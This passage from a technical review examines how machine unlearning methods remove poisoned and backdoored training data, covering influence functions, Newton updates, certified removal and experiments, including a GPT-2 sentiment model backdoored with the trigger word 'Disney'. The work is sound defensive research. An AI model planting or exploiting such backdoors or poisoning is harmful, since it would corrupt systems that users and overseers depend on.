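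Removing the whole group can therefore change the model far more than you would predict from the effects of single removals. Removing one patched image out of 5,000 barely moves the weight on the patch, because the other 4,999 still reinforce the backdoor. After all 5,000 are gone, nothing in the training data keeps the weight large, so it may move a long way, through regions where the curvature is quite different from where it started.

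### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose a correction to the influence function's underestimates. They calculate a Newton update for removing each sample alone and add these updates together. For logistic regression, this means dividing each sample's influence by $1-h_i$, where

$$h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^{\top}H^{-1}x_i$$

is the sample's leverage, roughly the share of the curvature in its own direction that the sample itself supplies. The correction always lengthens a sample's update and costs little extra computation.

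They tested it on five two-class problems: natural and artificial sounds, cats and dogs, trucks and cars, dogs and fish, and spam and ordinary email. The training sets had between 1,600 and 9,600 samples. For each problem, they converted the inputs into fixed lists of 512 to 3,294 features and trained a logistic regression on them. They then removed between 0.1% and 5% of the samples and retrained. The removed sets were random samples, clusters of similar samples, or samples with especially high influence on test loss or test predictions.

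The influence function usually underestimated the effect of removal, but it was accurate when there were many more samples than parameters or when a strong penalty kept the weights small. On cats and dogs, it didn't even rank the removed sets correctly by the size of their effect. The rescaled version came close to the retrained result in nearly every case and agreed well with the Newton update.

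In a simple poisoning test, Rubinstein and Hopkins added one wrongly labelled test image to the training set for trucks and cars, then predicted how removing it would change the model's score for that image. The influence function tended to underestimate the change, and the rescaled version was much closer. However, a single mislabelled image has no shared trigger, and Rubinstein and Hopkins don't expect the method to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

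Their theory assumes that different samples have gradients and Hessians pointing in nearly unrelated directions, which isn't true of samples that share a trigger. Suppose the loss is quadratic and 50 identical samples each have a leverage of 0.01. Together they supply half of the curvature in their direction, so the influence function covers 50% of the distance to the retrained model. Rescaling divides each sample's update by 0.99, which raises the total only to 50.5%. A Newton update for the whole group covers the full distance.

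### How the errors grow

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) worked out how the errors depend on the numbers of training samples $n$, parameters $d$ and removed samples $k$. They considered logistic regression on normally distributed features, with $k$ and $d$ both much smaller than $\sqrt n$. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Distance between | Average over random forget sets | Worst forget set |
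|---|---|---|
| Newton update and retrained model | $kd/n^2$ | $(kd+k^2)/n^2$ |
| Influence function and Newton update | $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ | $(k^2+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |

Doubling the number of removed samples $k$ doubles the Newton error when the samples are chosen at random, and can quadruple it for the worst forget sets once $k$ is larger than $d$.

When $k$ random samples are removed from a model with $d$ parameters, the gap between the influence function and the Newton update is $\sqrt{k/d}+\sqrt{d/k}$ times the Newton error. With 400 parameters and 4 removed samples, this factor is about 10, so nearly all of the influence function's error comes from using the wrong curvature. For the worst sets with $k$ much larger than $d$, both errors grow as $k^2/n^2$, and the result no longer shows that the Newton update is more accurate.

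An attacker picks the poisoned samples to have a strong joint effect, so they resemble a worst-case set more than a random one. But the worst-case result doesn't cover them, because it assumes normally distributed data, in which no group of samples shares a feature that the rest of the data lacks. The CIFAR-10 forget set is also far larger than the proof allows. It has 5,000 of the 50,000 images, while $\sqrt n$ is about 224. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect the same growth rates to hold for larger random removals, with minor changes.

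They also tested random removals from a set of film reviews. The Newton update was substantially more accurate than either the influence function or its rescaled version, especially for large removals. Multiplying the rescaled update by $n/(n-k)$ made it about as accurate as the Newton update. When 5,000 of 50,000 images are deleted, this factor is 1.11. The factor accounts for the smaller training set but not for the patch that the deleted images share.

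Another of their theorems applies to any smooth loss. If the retain loss curves sharply enough around the end of the Newton step, and its curvature changes slowly enough along the step, then the retain loss has a local minimum within a calculable distance of where the step ends. Earlier proofs needed strong curvature everywhere, which logistic regression doesn't have. In the example with 80 poisoned images, the new condition fails as well, because the retain curvature drops from 0.9 at the start of the step to about 0.01 at the end. Where the theorem applies, it limits the size of the error but not its direction, so the owner can't use it to determine whether the update has overshot.

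### An early test on flipped labels

Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, had already tried updates of this kind on poisoned data. They swapped labels between pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, so that some cats were labeled as trucks and some trucks as cats. Their network, which had 1.8 million parameters, reached 87% accuracy when trained on clean data and lost about 10% on average under the attack.

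To correct the labels, they used the difference between the gradients with the wrong and the right labels:

$$\Delta=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\text{wrong labels}}\nabla\ell-\sum_{\text{right labels}}\nabla\ell\Big)$$

In their first-order update, $\sigma$ is a rate that must be calibrated using a separate measure of how well unlearning has worked. Their "second-order update" replaces $\sigma$ with the inverse Hessian of the full training loss, which makes it an influence-function update. To limit memory use, they corrected the labels in batches of 512, and they changed only the network's last, fully connected layers.

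With 2,500 flipped labels, both updates brought accuracy close to that of the clean model. The first-order update took about 10 seconds and the second-order update 20.8 seconds, while retraining took over 15 minutes. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of flipped labels rose, and at 10,000, neither the updates nor fine-tuning could repair the network sufficiently.

That decline fits the idea that a local estimate gets worse as the group grows, but it doesn't show whether the updates went too far or stopped short, since either can lower accuracy. Changing only the last layers may also have left some of the damage in the earlier ones. The experiment also used flipped labels rather than a backdoor. The mislabelled cats had no patch in common, so the network had no simple rule to learn from them and there was no ASR to measure.

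### Retracing the training run

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, avoid inverting the Hessian. They go back through the original training run and estimate how the parameters would have drifted apart if a sample had been missing. If $v_t$ is the estimated difference after training step $t$, then

$$v_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,v_t+\frac{\eta}{|B|}\nabla\ell(\theta_t;u)$$

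Here $\eta$ is the training step size, $H_t$ is the Hessian on the current batch, $|B|$ is the batch size and $u$ is the deleted sample. The last term appears only at steps whose batch contained $u$. To unlearn $u$, the owner adds the final $v$ to the parameters. For a group of samples, the owner adds up their separate vectors.

The training step size determines whether errors in this estimate shrink. In a direction with curvature 10, a step size of 0.05 multiplies the existing error by 0.5 at each step. A step size of 0.15 multiplies it by −0.5, so it shrinks but changes sign each time. A step size of 0.25 multiplies it by −1.5, making it nearly 58 times as large after ten steps. If the curvature always lies between $\lambda$ and $M$, choosing $\eta$ below $2/(M+\lambda)$ ensures that existing errors shrink. Neural networks can also have directions with negative curvature, where the factor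 is above 1 and errors grow for any step size.

Because the Hessian $H_t$ still includes the deleted sample, $v$ settles at the influence-function update if training uses all the data at every step and converges on a strictly convex loss. This update falls short on a parabola. When training stops earlier, $v$ estimates the result of retraining for the same number of steps. That result can be closer to what retraining would produce in practice than the minimum that a Newton update approximates.

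Qiao and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten digits. After they removed 30% of the samples from a logistic regression with a strong penalty, their method's parameters were 0.210 from the retrained ones. The Newton and influence-function updates were both 0.247 away, and their distances matched to five decimal places, consistent with the finding that a strong penalty makes the two methods nearly equal. On a small convolutional network with 21,840 parameters, both updates estimated the size of the parameter change well for some forget sets and badly for others.

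Retracing also had trouble on a larger network, a ResNet-18 that Qiao and colleagues trained on three datasets. They removed 50 images in each case.

| Dataset | Test accuracy, unlearned | Test accuracy, retrained | Error on retained images, unlearned | Error on retained images, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| CelebA (gender) | 95.6% | 95.7% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
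| LFW (29 people) | 71.9% | 80.9% | 14.9% | 4.1% |

On LFW, a set of 984 face photographs, the unlearned model misclassified 11 of the 50 deleted images, close to the retrained model's 13. None of the deleted images carried a trigger. The update also considerably worsened the model's performance on the retained images, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to unstable training. They used different step sizes for the three datasets, so these results can't show how much of the damage came from the step size.

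### What fails to carry over to deep networks

Most of the reasoning above assumes a convex loss. In a deep network, the retain loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. If the starting curvature in the one-parameter formula is close to zero, the Newton update can far overshoot the retrained model. If it is negative, the update can move away from the retrained model. Damping can prevent both problems, but it also shortens the step in directions where the curvature really is small, possibly including the trigger direction.

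Training also usually stops before the gradient of the full loss reaches zero. The forget gradient is then not exactly opposite to the retain gradient, so an update based on it has some error even before the inverse Hessian is applied. The owner must also approximate the Hessian, because it has about 120 trillion entries for a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters.

For non-convex losses, Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that a local minimum lies near the Newton step when their conditions hold, but they point out that a training algorithm need not find that minimum. There is reason to doubt that it would with a backdoor, because a poisoned network learns filters or groups of neurons that respond to the patch. Their experiments used fixed features, so they did not test this case. Without the poison, nothing in training would lead a network to develop these features. A Newton update might find nearby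 weights that fit the retain set and don't use those neurons' output, while the neurons themselves stay in the network.

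## What do the gradient residual and loss perturbation control?

An owner who has unlearned the poisoned samples can't measure the distance to the retrained model without retraining. But they still have the retain set, so they can compute the gradient of the retain loss at the new parameters. This gradient is zero at the retrained model, so a nonzero gradient after unlearning indicates error. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein et al., 2020) calls this gradient the gradient residual. Its method uses a Newton update to keep the residual small and adds random noise to the training loss to hide what is left.

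### What a certificate guarantees

Guo and colleagues define certified removal for one deleted sample, using the inequality given earlier for approximate unlearning. Their strict form sets $\delta=0$, which keeps the ratio of the two probabilities between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$.

A certificate limits both overshoot and undershoot. Suppose the certificate covers the whole forget set with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.0001$, and the retrained models have an average attack success rate (ASR) of 1.2%. Then the average ASR after unlearning must lie between about 0.44% and 3.3%. These are averages over the random noise, so a single model can fall outside the range.

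Guo and colleagues explain why getting close to the retrained parameters isn't enough. Suppose each training sample has its own feature, and a linear model puts weight on that feature only if it trained on the sample. If unlearning leaves a tiny weight there, the model is very close to the retrained one, whose weight is exactly zero, but anyone who sees the tiny weight can tell that the sample was in the training data. An owner who only wants to stop a backdoor may not mind, because a tiny weight hardly changes any prediction. Guo and colleagues designed their method for people's requests to delete their data, so it hides even small errors.

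### From the residual to the distance

Guo and colleagues train a linear model by minimising

$$L(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w;x_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda n}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The second term penalizes large weights. It also makes the loss strongly convex, which means the curvature in every direction is at least some positive number $\mu$. After $m$ deletions, $\mu$ is at least $\lambda(n-m)$.

Strong convexity turns the residual into a limit on distance. The gradient of the retain loss is zero at the retrained parameters $\theta_r$ and grows by at least $\mu$ for each unit of distance from them. An unlearned model at $\theta_u$ therefore satisfies

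$$\lVert\theta_u-\theta_r\rVert\;\le\;\frac{\lVert\nabla L_R(\theta_u)\rVert}{\mu}$$

If the inputs have length at most 1, a linear model's score on any input, including an image with the trigger, differs from the retrained model's by at most this distance.

The limit depends on $\mu$ as much as on the residual. The earlier logistic-regression example had ten retained images with a white corner and 80 poisoned ones. It had no penalty, so its loss was not strongly convex. Before unlearning, the residual was 8 and the weight was 4.39 from its retrained value. The Newton update cut the size of the residual to about 1 but overshot, leaving the weight 4.49 past the retrained value. The influence-function update left a residual of 6.7, but the weight was only 3.4 from the retrained value. An owner who chose the update with the smaller residual would have chosen the worse model. The Newton update's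 residual was small because the retain loss is almost flat where that update ended.

### Which side of the retrained model?

The length of the residual, like distance, does not indicate direction. In the earlier one-parameter example, the gradient of the retain loss is $80w$, so the residual has length 9.6 at both $w=0.12$ and $w=-0.12$.

To find the direction, the owner can take the inner product of the residual with the update, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

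$$\nabla L_R(\theta_u)\cdot(\theta_u-\theta_o)$$

where $\theta_o$ stands for the original parameters. If the inner product is negative, the retain loss was still falling when the update stopped. If it is positive, the loss was rising again, so with a convex loss the update has passed the lowest point on its line.

| Update | New $w$ | Change in $w$ | Residual | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
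| Influence function | 0.04 | −0.16 | 3.2 | −0.51 |
| Newton | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand-set rate | −0.12 | −0.32 | −9.6 | 3.07 |

The test is also correct in the logistic example, where it is positive for the Newton update and negative for the influence function. With a single parameter and a convex loss, it is always correct because there is only one line, and that line passes through the retrained model.

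With more parameters, the lowest point on the update's line may be far from the retrained model. Suppose the retain loss has curvatures of 100 and 1, as in the earlier case, and both weights start one unit above their retrained values. A first-order update with a rate of 0.02 moves the first weight two units, twice as far as it should go, and the second only 0.02 units. The inner product is about 200, so the test indicates an overshoot. If the second weight is the one that responds to the trigger, the backdoor is almost intact.

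This is a realistic worry for backdoors because the retained images rarely contain the trigger. The retain loss is therefore likely to be flat in the direction that matters most, and steeper directions will determine the sign of the inner product. The test is more useful if the owner also computes the inner product separately for groups of parameters, though it is hard to tell which parameters in a deep network belong to the trigger.

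### How large can the residual be?

A certificate needs an upper limit on the length of the residual. The Newton update's only error comes from the change in curvature along its path, so Guo and colleagues bound that change. For least-squares regression the curvature never changes, and the residual is exactly zero. For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, their worst-case bounds for deleting one sample and for deleting $m$ samples in one batch are

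$$\frac{1}{\lambda^2(n-1)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{m^2}{\lambda^2(n-m)}$$

When the owner deletes samples in a batch, the bound grows with the square of the number of deletions, because the owner calculates the curvature only once, at the original parameters. The bound grows only in proportion to the number of deletions if the owner deletes samples one at a time and recalculates the curvature after each.

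With $\lambda=0.01$ and 50,000 training images, the bound for deleting one image is about 0.2. For a forget set of 5,000 poisoned images, the bound is about 5.6 million if they are deleted in one batch and about 1,000 if they are deleted one at a time. Before any update, the residual is at most 2 per deleted image, or 10,000 in total, so the batch bound is over 500 times larger than the limit with no update.

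A second bound uses the actual data. If $X$ is the table of retained inputs, with one row per sample, and $\Delta$ is the update, then for logistic regression

$$\lVert\nabla L_R(w_u)\rVert\;\le\;\tfrac14\,\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\lVert X\Delta\rVert$$

Here $\lVert X\rVert$ is the largest factor by which multiplying by the table can lengthen a weight vector. The last factor measures how much the update changes the scores of the retained samples. If the trigger is a feature that no retained sample has, and the update changes only that feature's weight, this factor is zero and so is the residual. This agrees with the earlier result that the Newton update is exact for such a trigger when the penalty is quadratic.

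Guo and colleagues compared worst-case and data-dependent bounds on the gradient residual for a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 8s. The worst-case bounds were several orders of magnitude higher than the data-dependent ones, which were still far above the true residual. When samples were removed in batches of ten, the data-dependent bound grew roughly linearly rather than quadratically. The bound also varied greatly between samples. Removing oddly shaped digits required the largest updates, and removing typical ones required the smallest.

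### How loss perturbation hides an error

Even a short residual can point in a direction that reveals the deleted sample. To hide it, Guo and colleagues add a random linear term to the loss before training:

$$L_b(w)=L(w)+b^{\top}w$$

The owner draws a secret list $b$ of random numbers, one for each parameter. The loss perturbation term tilts the whole loss surface without changing its curvature, so the trained and retrained models both move.

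In the one-parameter example with $b=8$, the slope of the full loss becomes $100w-12$. The poisoned model moves from 0.2 to 0.12, and the retrained model moves from 0 to −0.1. The gradient of the poison loss at 0.12 is −17.6, so the update with the hand-set rate of 0.02 ends at $0.12-0.352=-0.232$. This is 1.6 times the distance to the retrained model, the same ratio as without the noise. Loss perturbation therefore does not correct the overshoot, and the gap to the retrained model widens slightly, from 0.12 to 0.132.

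The perturbation $b$ changes how much an outsider can learn from the result. Retraining would also have ended at −0.232 if $b$ had been 18.56 instead of 8. In general, an unlearned model with residual $u$ is exactly the model that retraining would have produced with $b-u$ in place of $b$. If the noise is spread so widely that $b$ and $b-u$ are almost equally likely, nobody who sees the model can tell whether it came from unlearning or retraining.

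Guo and colleagues prove this for two kinds of noise. Let $\beta$ be the upper limit on the residual and $d$ the number of parameters. The first kind has a density proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon\lVert b\rVert/\beta}$, which gives the strict guarantee with $\delta=0$. The second draws each entry of $b$ from a bell curve with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\frac{c\,\beta}{\varepsilon},\qquad\text{where}\quad\delta=1.5\,e^{-c^2/2}$$

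For $\delta=0.0001$, $c$ is about 4.4. The first kind of noise has an average length of $d\beta/\varepsilon$, and the second has a typical length of $\sqrt d\,c\beta/\varepsilon$. With $d=1{,}000$ parameters and $\varepsilon=1$, these lengths are $1{,}000\beta$ and about $139\beta$.

An owner could use this formula to hide even the large overshoot in the example. A residual of 9.6 needs noise with a standard deviation of about 42, ignoring the small effect of $b$ on the residual. But noise that strong would spread the retrained models' values of $w$ with a standard deviation of 0.53, putting about a third of them above 0.2, the value that gave the original model its backdoor. The overshooting model would be hard to distinguish from a retrained one mainly because the retrained models would vary so much.

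An owner who relies on a certificate should therefore check how much noise it required. Little noise means the update was accurate, but with a lot of noise, the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ can hold even if the update falls far short of the retrained model or far overshoots it.

### The residual budget and what it costs

The owner has to choose $\sigma$ before training, without knowing which samples they will delete. This choice sets a budget of $\sigma\varepsilon/c$ for the residual. Each removal adds its bound to a running total, and when the total passes the budget, the owner must retrain from scratch with new noise. For example, with $\sigma=10$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.0001$, the budget is about 2.3, which covers 11 removals at the worst-case bound of 0.2 per image.

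Covering all 5,000 poisoned images one at a time at that bound would require a $\sigma$ of about 4,400. With 1,000 parameters, noise on that scale would typically move the weight vector by more than twice the maximum length the penalty allows it without noise. The data-dependent bound makes the method much more practical, but it is uncertain how much it would help with a large group of images that share a trigger.

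Guo and colleagues found a useful tradeoff between accuracy and fast removal for ordinary samples. They trained linear classifiers on a million images of ten kinds of scene, using features from a network already trained on public data. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%, but the classifiers could support over 10,000 removals before retraining. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. The drop in accuracy comes partly from the noise and partly from a stronger penalty, which makes the residuals smaller. The owner loses that accuracy even if nobody asks for a deletion.

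Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, showed that an attacker can design training data that uses up the residual budget sooner and forces the owner to retrain.

The method covers only the final linear classifier, so if the owner trained the feature network on the poisoned images too, any features that respond to the trigger remain.

For private training data, Guo and colleagues suggest training the feature network with differential privacy, which limits how much any one sample can affect it. They tested this on photographs of house numbers, with models that supported ten removals. At an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.1, accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy. But the privacy guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of samples removed. If $\varepsilon=0.1$ covers ten removals, then 5,000 poisoned images would need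 $\varepsilon=50$, which is too large to limit their effect in practice.

### Models with as many parameters as samples

The worst-case bounds above look reassuring when there are many samples and few parameters. In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) studied the case where both numbers grow in proportion. Their models are still convex, with a strongly convex penalty. They add noise to the parameters after the update instead of to the training loss, and the amount depends on the distance between the updated and retrained parameters.

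They concluded that a single Newton step isn't enough, even to remove one sample. In their experiments with logistic regression, the distance left to the retrained model shrank like $p^{-0.5}$ after one step and like $p^{-1.5}$ after two, as the number of parameters $p$ grew. The second step starts much closer to the retrained model and recalculates the curvature there, so its parabola fits better.

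Their noise has the same shape as Guo and colleagues' first kind. For a remaining distance $r$, its typical length is $pr/\varepsilon$, so the noise needed after one step doesn't become harmless as the model grows. In *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025) found that one step is enough under a different definition of the certificate. This definition requires unlearned and retrained models to be at least as hard to tell apart as two bell curves whose centres are $\varepsilon$ standard deviations apart. Noise drawn from a bell curve suits this definition, and its length is only about $\sqrt p\,r/\varepsilon$.

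The table gives the difference for 10,000 samples, 10,000 parameters and $\varepsilon=0.1$, leaving out constants. The scores have a spread of about 1.

| Newton steps | Certificate and noise | Distance before noise | Length of noise | Typical change in a new input's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strict, Laplace | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 2 | Strict, Laplace | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1 | Gaussian | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |

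With $\varepsilon=0.1$, someone guessing whether a model came from unlearning or retraining would be right only slightly more than half the time under either definition. The strict definition is harder to satisfy because its limit on the ratio must hold for every outcome, including extremely rare ones. Pandey and colleagues therefore attribute the need for a second step to the strict definition, not to the Newton update. For an owner who wants to be close to the retrained model, the second step is still the better use of computation, because it reduces the error, while the Gaussian certificate only makes the error easier to hide.

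Neither result covers a large set of poisoned images. Zou and colleagues' guarantee requires the number of deletions $m$ to grow more slowly than $n^{1/3}$, and Pandey and colleagues' requires it to grow more slowly than $n^{1/4}$. For $n = 50{,}000$ samples, these are about 37 and 15. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, the error grew in proportion to $m$ after one step and $m^2$ after two, so the second step's advantage shrinks as the forget set grows. Both papers also assume that all samples come from the same distribution, but images with an attacker's patch come from a different one.

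### Less noise for the same certificate

Many certificates add enough noise for the worst possible dataset. In *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) argue that unlearning needs less. Unlearning only has to hide the deleted samples, whereas differential privacy has to hide every sample, because the unlearned and retrained models share a retain set. The noise can therefore depend on the retain set without revealing anything about the deletion.

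They define retain sensitivity as the largest change in the result that any $m$ extra samples could cause when added to that retain set and then unlearned. For example, suppose the result is the median of a retain set of 101 values, which can lie anywhere from 0 to 1,000 and are spaced one apart near the middle. Ten extra samples can move this median by at most 5. In the worst possible dataset, ten samples could move it by 1,000, so noise based on that case would be 200 times as large.

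Heinzler and colleagues prove that noise based on retain sensitivity is enough for the standard guarantee, and they apply it to the Newton update by using the retain set's actual curvature in place of a worst-case minimum. They leave open how to compute the sensitivity efficiently. The reduction in noise may be small for a backdoor, because a retain set with no triggered images has little curvature in the trigger's direction.

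Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, go further and fit the noise to the particular sample that the owner deletes. They unlearn by running more gradient steps on the retain set, with noise in each step. During the original training, they record how strongly sample $i$ pulled on the parameters:

$$N_i=\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}c^{\,T+K-1-k}\,\eta\,\lVert\nabla\ell(\theta_k;x_i,y_i)\rVert$$

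Here $T$ is the number of training steps, $K$ the number of unlearning steps and $\eta$ the step size. After one gradient step, the difference between two models is at most $c$ times what it was, where $c$ is at most 1. A pull early in training therefore counts less than a late one. With $c=0.99$, running 100 unlearning steps reduces $N_i$ to 37% of its earlier value. The noise in each step is proportional to $N_i$, so an easy sample needs less noise.

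In Benarroch and colleagues' experiments on features from a fixed image network, the noise needed for the same certificate varied about tenfold between samples. With deterministic training, the owner adds noise only when a deletion request arrives, so a model that never receives one loses no accuracy. They also point out that Newton certificates assume training has reached the minimum. If training stopped early, the remaining optimisation error carries over into the certificate and can make it useless. Their certificate avoids this problem because it follows the actual training run.

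Each certificate covers one fixed deletion request, not a series. That is enough for an owner who has a complete list of poisoned samples and wants to delete them once. For a group of samples, the method uses the length of their summed gradients, which will be large if the poisoned images all push the model towards the same response to the trigger. The proofs also assume convexity, so they don't extend to retraining a whole deep network.

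### When a backdoored model has no residual

A large network can often fit every training sample, including the poisoned ones. If it does, a loss that is lowest when the prediction equals the label has zero gradient on every sample, so the retain gradient is zero before unlearning begins. The residual is then as small as possible even though the backdoor still works perfectly.

A linear model with two weights shows how this happens. Let $w_1$ respond to the shape of a frog and $w_2$ to the patch, and let −1 stand for "frog" and +1 for "airplane". The retained frog has features $(1,0)$ and label −1, and the patched frog has features $(1,1)$ and label +1. The weights $(-1,2)$ fit both exactly. The retain loss is zero there, and also at $(-1,0)$, where the patch has no effect, and at $(-1,-5)$, where the patch moves the output strongly toward "frog". The residual is zero at all three, so a zero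 residual is compatible with an intact backdoor, a removed one, or a large overshoot.

Adding a weak penalty makes the loss strongly convex but doesn't make the residual much more informative. With a penalty of $0.0005\lVert w\rVert^2$, the retrained weights are almost exactly $(-1,0)$. At the backdoored weights $(-1,2)$, the residual has a length of only 0.0022. Dividing this by the minimum curvature, 0.001, gives a distance of up to 2.2 from the retrained weights. The true distance is 2.

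*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* proves that this defeats a whole family of methods. It considers any update of the form

$$\theta_u=\theta_o-P_R\nabla L_R(\theta_o)+P_F\nabla L_F(\theta_o)+\xi$$

where $P_R$ and $P_F$ are matrices that rescale the gradients without reversing them, and $\xi$ is random noise that averages to zero. The family includes single steps of gradient ascent and influence-function updates. If the original model fits all its data, both gradients are zero and the result is $\theta_o+\xi$, the original model with noise.

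The proof applies exactly only when the gradients are zero. With the usual classification loss, $-\ln p$, the gradients become very small but never reach zero, so repeated ascent can still escape the region where they are small. However, the residual is no longer informative to the owner, because a starting value near zero gives no useful scale for judging a final value near zero.

The paper proposes a different target. Among all the models that fit the retain set, it chooses the simplest one, for example the one with the smallest weights:

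$$\min_\theta\;\lVert\theta\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\theta,x_i)=y_i\ \text{for every retained sample}$$

where $f$ is the model's output. Solving this directly would amount to retraining, so the paper uses an approximation that starts from the original model. It looks for a change $\Delta$ that makes the weights as small as possible while satisfying

$$\nabla f(\theta_o,x_i)\cdot\Delta=0$$

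for every retained sample. This condition uses the gradient of the output instead of the gradient of the loss. The output gradient shows how a prediction would change if each weight changed, and it generally doesn't vanish when the prediction is correct.

In the two-weight example, the output gradient on the retained frog is $(1,0)$, so only $w_2$ can change. The smallest weights that satisfy the condition are $(-1,0)$, and with these weights the patch no longer has any effect. The paper proves that the method is exact for linear models. In nonlinear networks the condition holds only approximately, so the practical algorithm, MinNorm-OG, also limits the size of each change and alternates these changes with ordinary descent on the retain loss.

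The paper reports a test of this on a small network that learned the curve $y=\sin x$ from clean points and the false value 1.5 from poisoned ones. The table gives the median, over 20 trials, of the largest gap between the network's output after unlearning and the sine curve.

| Method | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 3.56 | 27.7 | 1,700 |
| Descent on the retain set | 3.38 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
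| Ascent and descent together | 3.70 | 1.81 | 2.29 |
| Descent with a penalty on the weights | 3.38 | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| MinNorm-OG | 1.89 | 1.07 | 0.84 |

Gradient ascent ended 1,700 units from a curve that ranges only from −1 to 1, far beyond anything retraining would produce. Descent on the retain set struggled to leave the poisoned solution, because that solution already fitted the clean points. MinNorm-OG did best at every stage, but its gap of 0.84 is still large for this curve. The poisoned points had no trigger, and the experiment compares the results with the true curve instead of a set of retrained networks.

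Defining the target as the simplest model that fits the retain set is also a choice. Ordinary training doesn't necessarily find that model, so a network that matched it exactly could still differ from the networks that retraining would give. The definition is sensible for a backdoor, since giving weight to a trigger that never appears in the retain set doesn't improve the fit there.

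## Are poisoned samples harder to subtract than ordinary ones?

Poisoned samples are usually harder to subtract than ordinary ones, but most of the evidence comes from methods that stopped short of the retrained model or moved away from it, not from methods that overshot it. Removing a few hundred random photographs hardly changes a network, so an unlearning method that does almost nothing can still end up close to the retrained model. Attackers choose poisoned samples for their effect on the model, so removing them takes a bigger change, and a method that does almost nothing visibly fails.

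### Eight methods and four kinds of poison

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods, giving each the full list of poisoned samples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. They applied the methods to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and to GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews to classify each as positive or negative.

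Only one of their four attacks was a backdoor. The trigger was the word "Disney", which occurs in 355 training reviews. The researchers replaced the sentiment label on those reviews with "Disney" so the model would learn to answer "Disney" whenever a review contained the word. None of the methods they tried on GPT-2 removed the backdoor, and retraining the last three layers from scratch also reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews to zero. Only 58 test reviews contain the trigger, so each one counts for 1.7 percentage points.

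The other attacks have no trigger. In Witches' Brew, a targeted attack, the attacker slightly alters correctly labelled images so that a network trained on them misclassifies one particular test image. It worked on about 29 of the 100 test images Pawelczyk and colleagues tried, so they could test unlearning only on those. In the indiscriminate attack, the attacker tries to lower accuracy on everything by picking a set of bad parameters, then altering training images until the gradient of the training loss nearly vanishes there, so that training can settle at them.

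The Gaussian attack adds random noise $\xi$ to each chosen image and keeps the correct label. It barely affects accuracy, but it leaves a trace that the experimenter can measure. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the clean image, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, the trace is

$$I=\frac{\langle g,\xi\rangle}{\sigma\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

For a model that never trained on the noisy image, $I$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training on the image shifts that curve. The experimenter sets a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of fresh noise, then measures the percentage of training noise it flags. For a retrained model, that percentage is also 1%.

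The table gives results for 750 Gaussian and 1,250 indiscriminate poisoned images on ResNet-18. The share of the distance covered, $s$, is calculated from the published averages.

| Method | Gaussian noise detected | $s$ | Test accuracy, indiscriminate attack | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 2.8% | 0 | 69.6% | 0 |
| Retraining | 1.0% | 1 | 89.2% | 1 |
| Descent on the retain set | 2.8% | 0 | 86.7% | 0.87 |
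| The same with added noise | 1.5% | 0.72 | – | – |
| Last three layers from scratch | 2.6% | 0.11 | 43.3% | −1.34 |
| SCRUB | – | – | 84.2% | 0.74 |
| Ascent and descent together | 2.4% | 0.22 | 10% | −3.04 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 0.56 | 10% | −3.04 |

No method overshot on either measure, and three lowered test accuracy. Gradient ascent removed over half of the Gaussian trace, but test accuracy in that experiment fell to 62.1%, compared with 89.9% for the retrained model. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' results, SCRUB recovered between half and three quarters of the accuracy lost to indiscriminate poison, depending on the number of poisoned images, although they write that it fails completely.

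*MUBox* also found that success varied with the type and setting of the attack. When the attack flipped labels instead of adding a trigger, a method called PGU preserved test accuracy when it removed 2,500 images but not when it removed 5,000.

In the Gaussian experiments, each poisoned image has its own independent noise, so the images share no pattern, and they do the model little harm. Although these images are close to ordinary samples, most unlearning methods left a good part of their trace in the model. Most of the same methods appeared to succeed on a standard membership-inference test. Poisoned samples may therefore seem harder to remove than ordinary ones partly because poison makes incomplete removal easier to detect.

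### Does poison move the model further?

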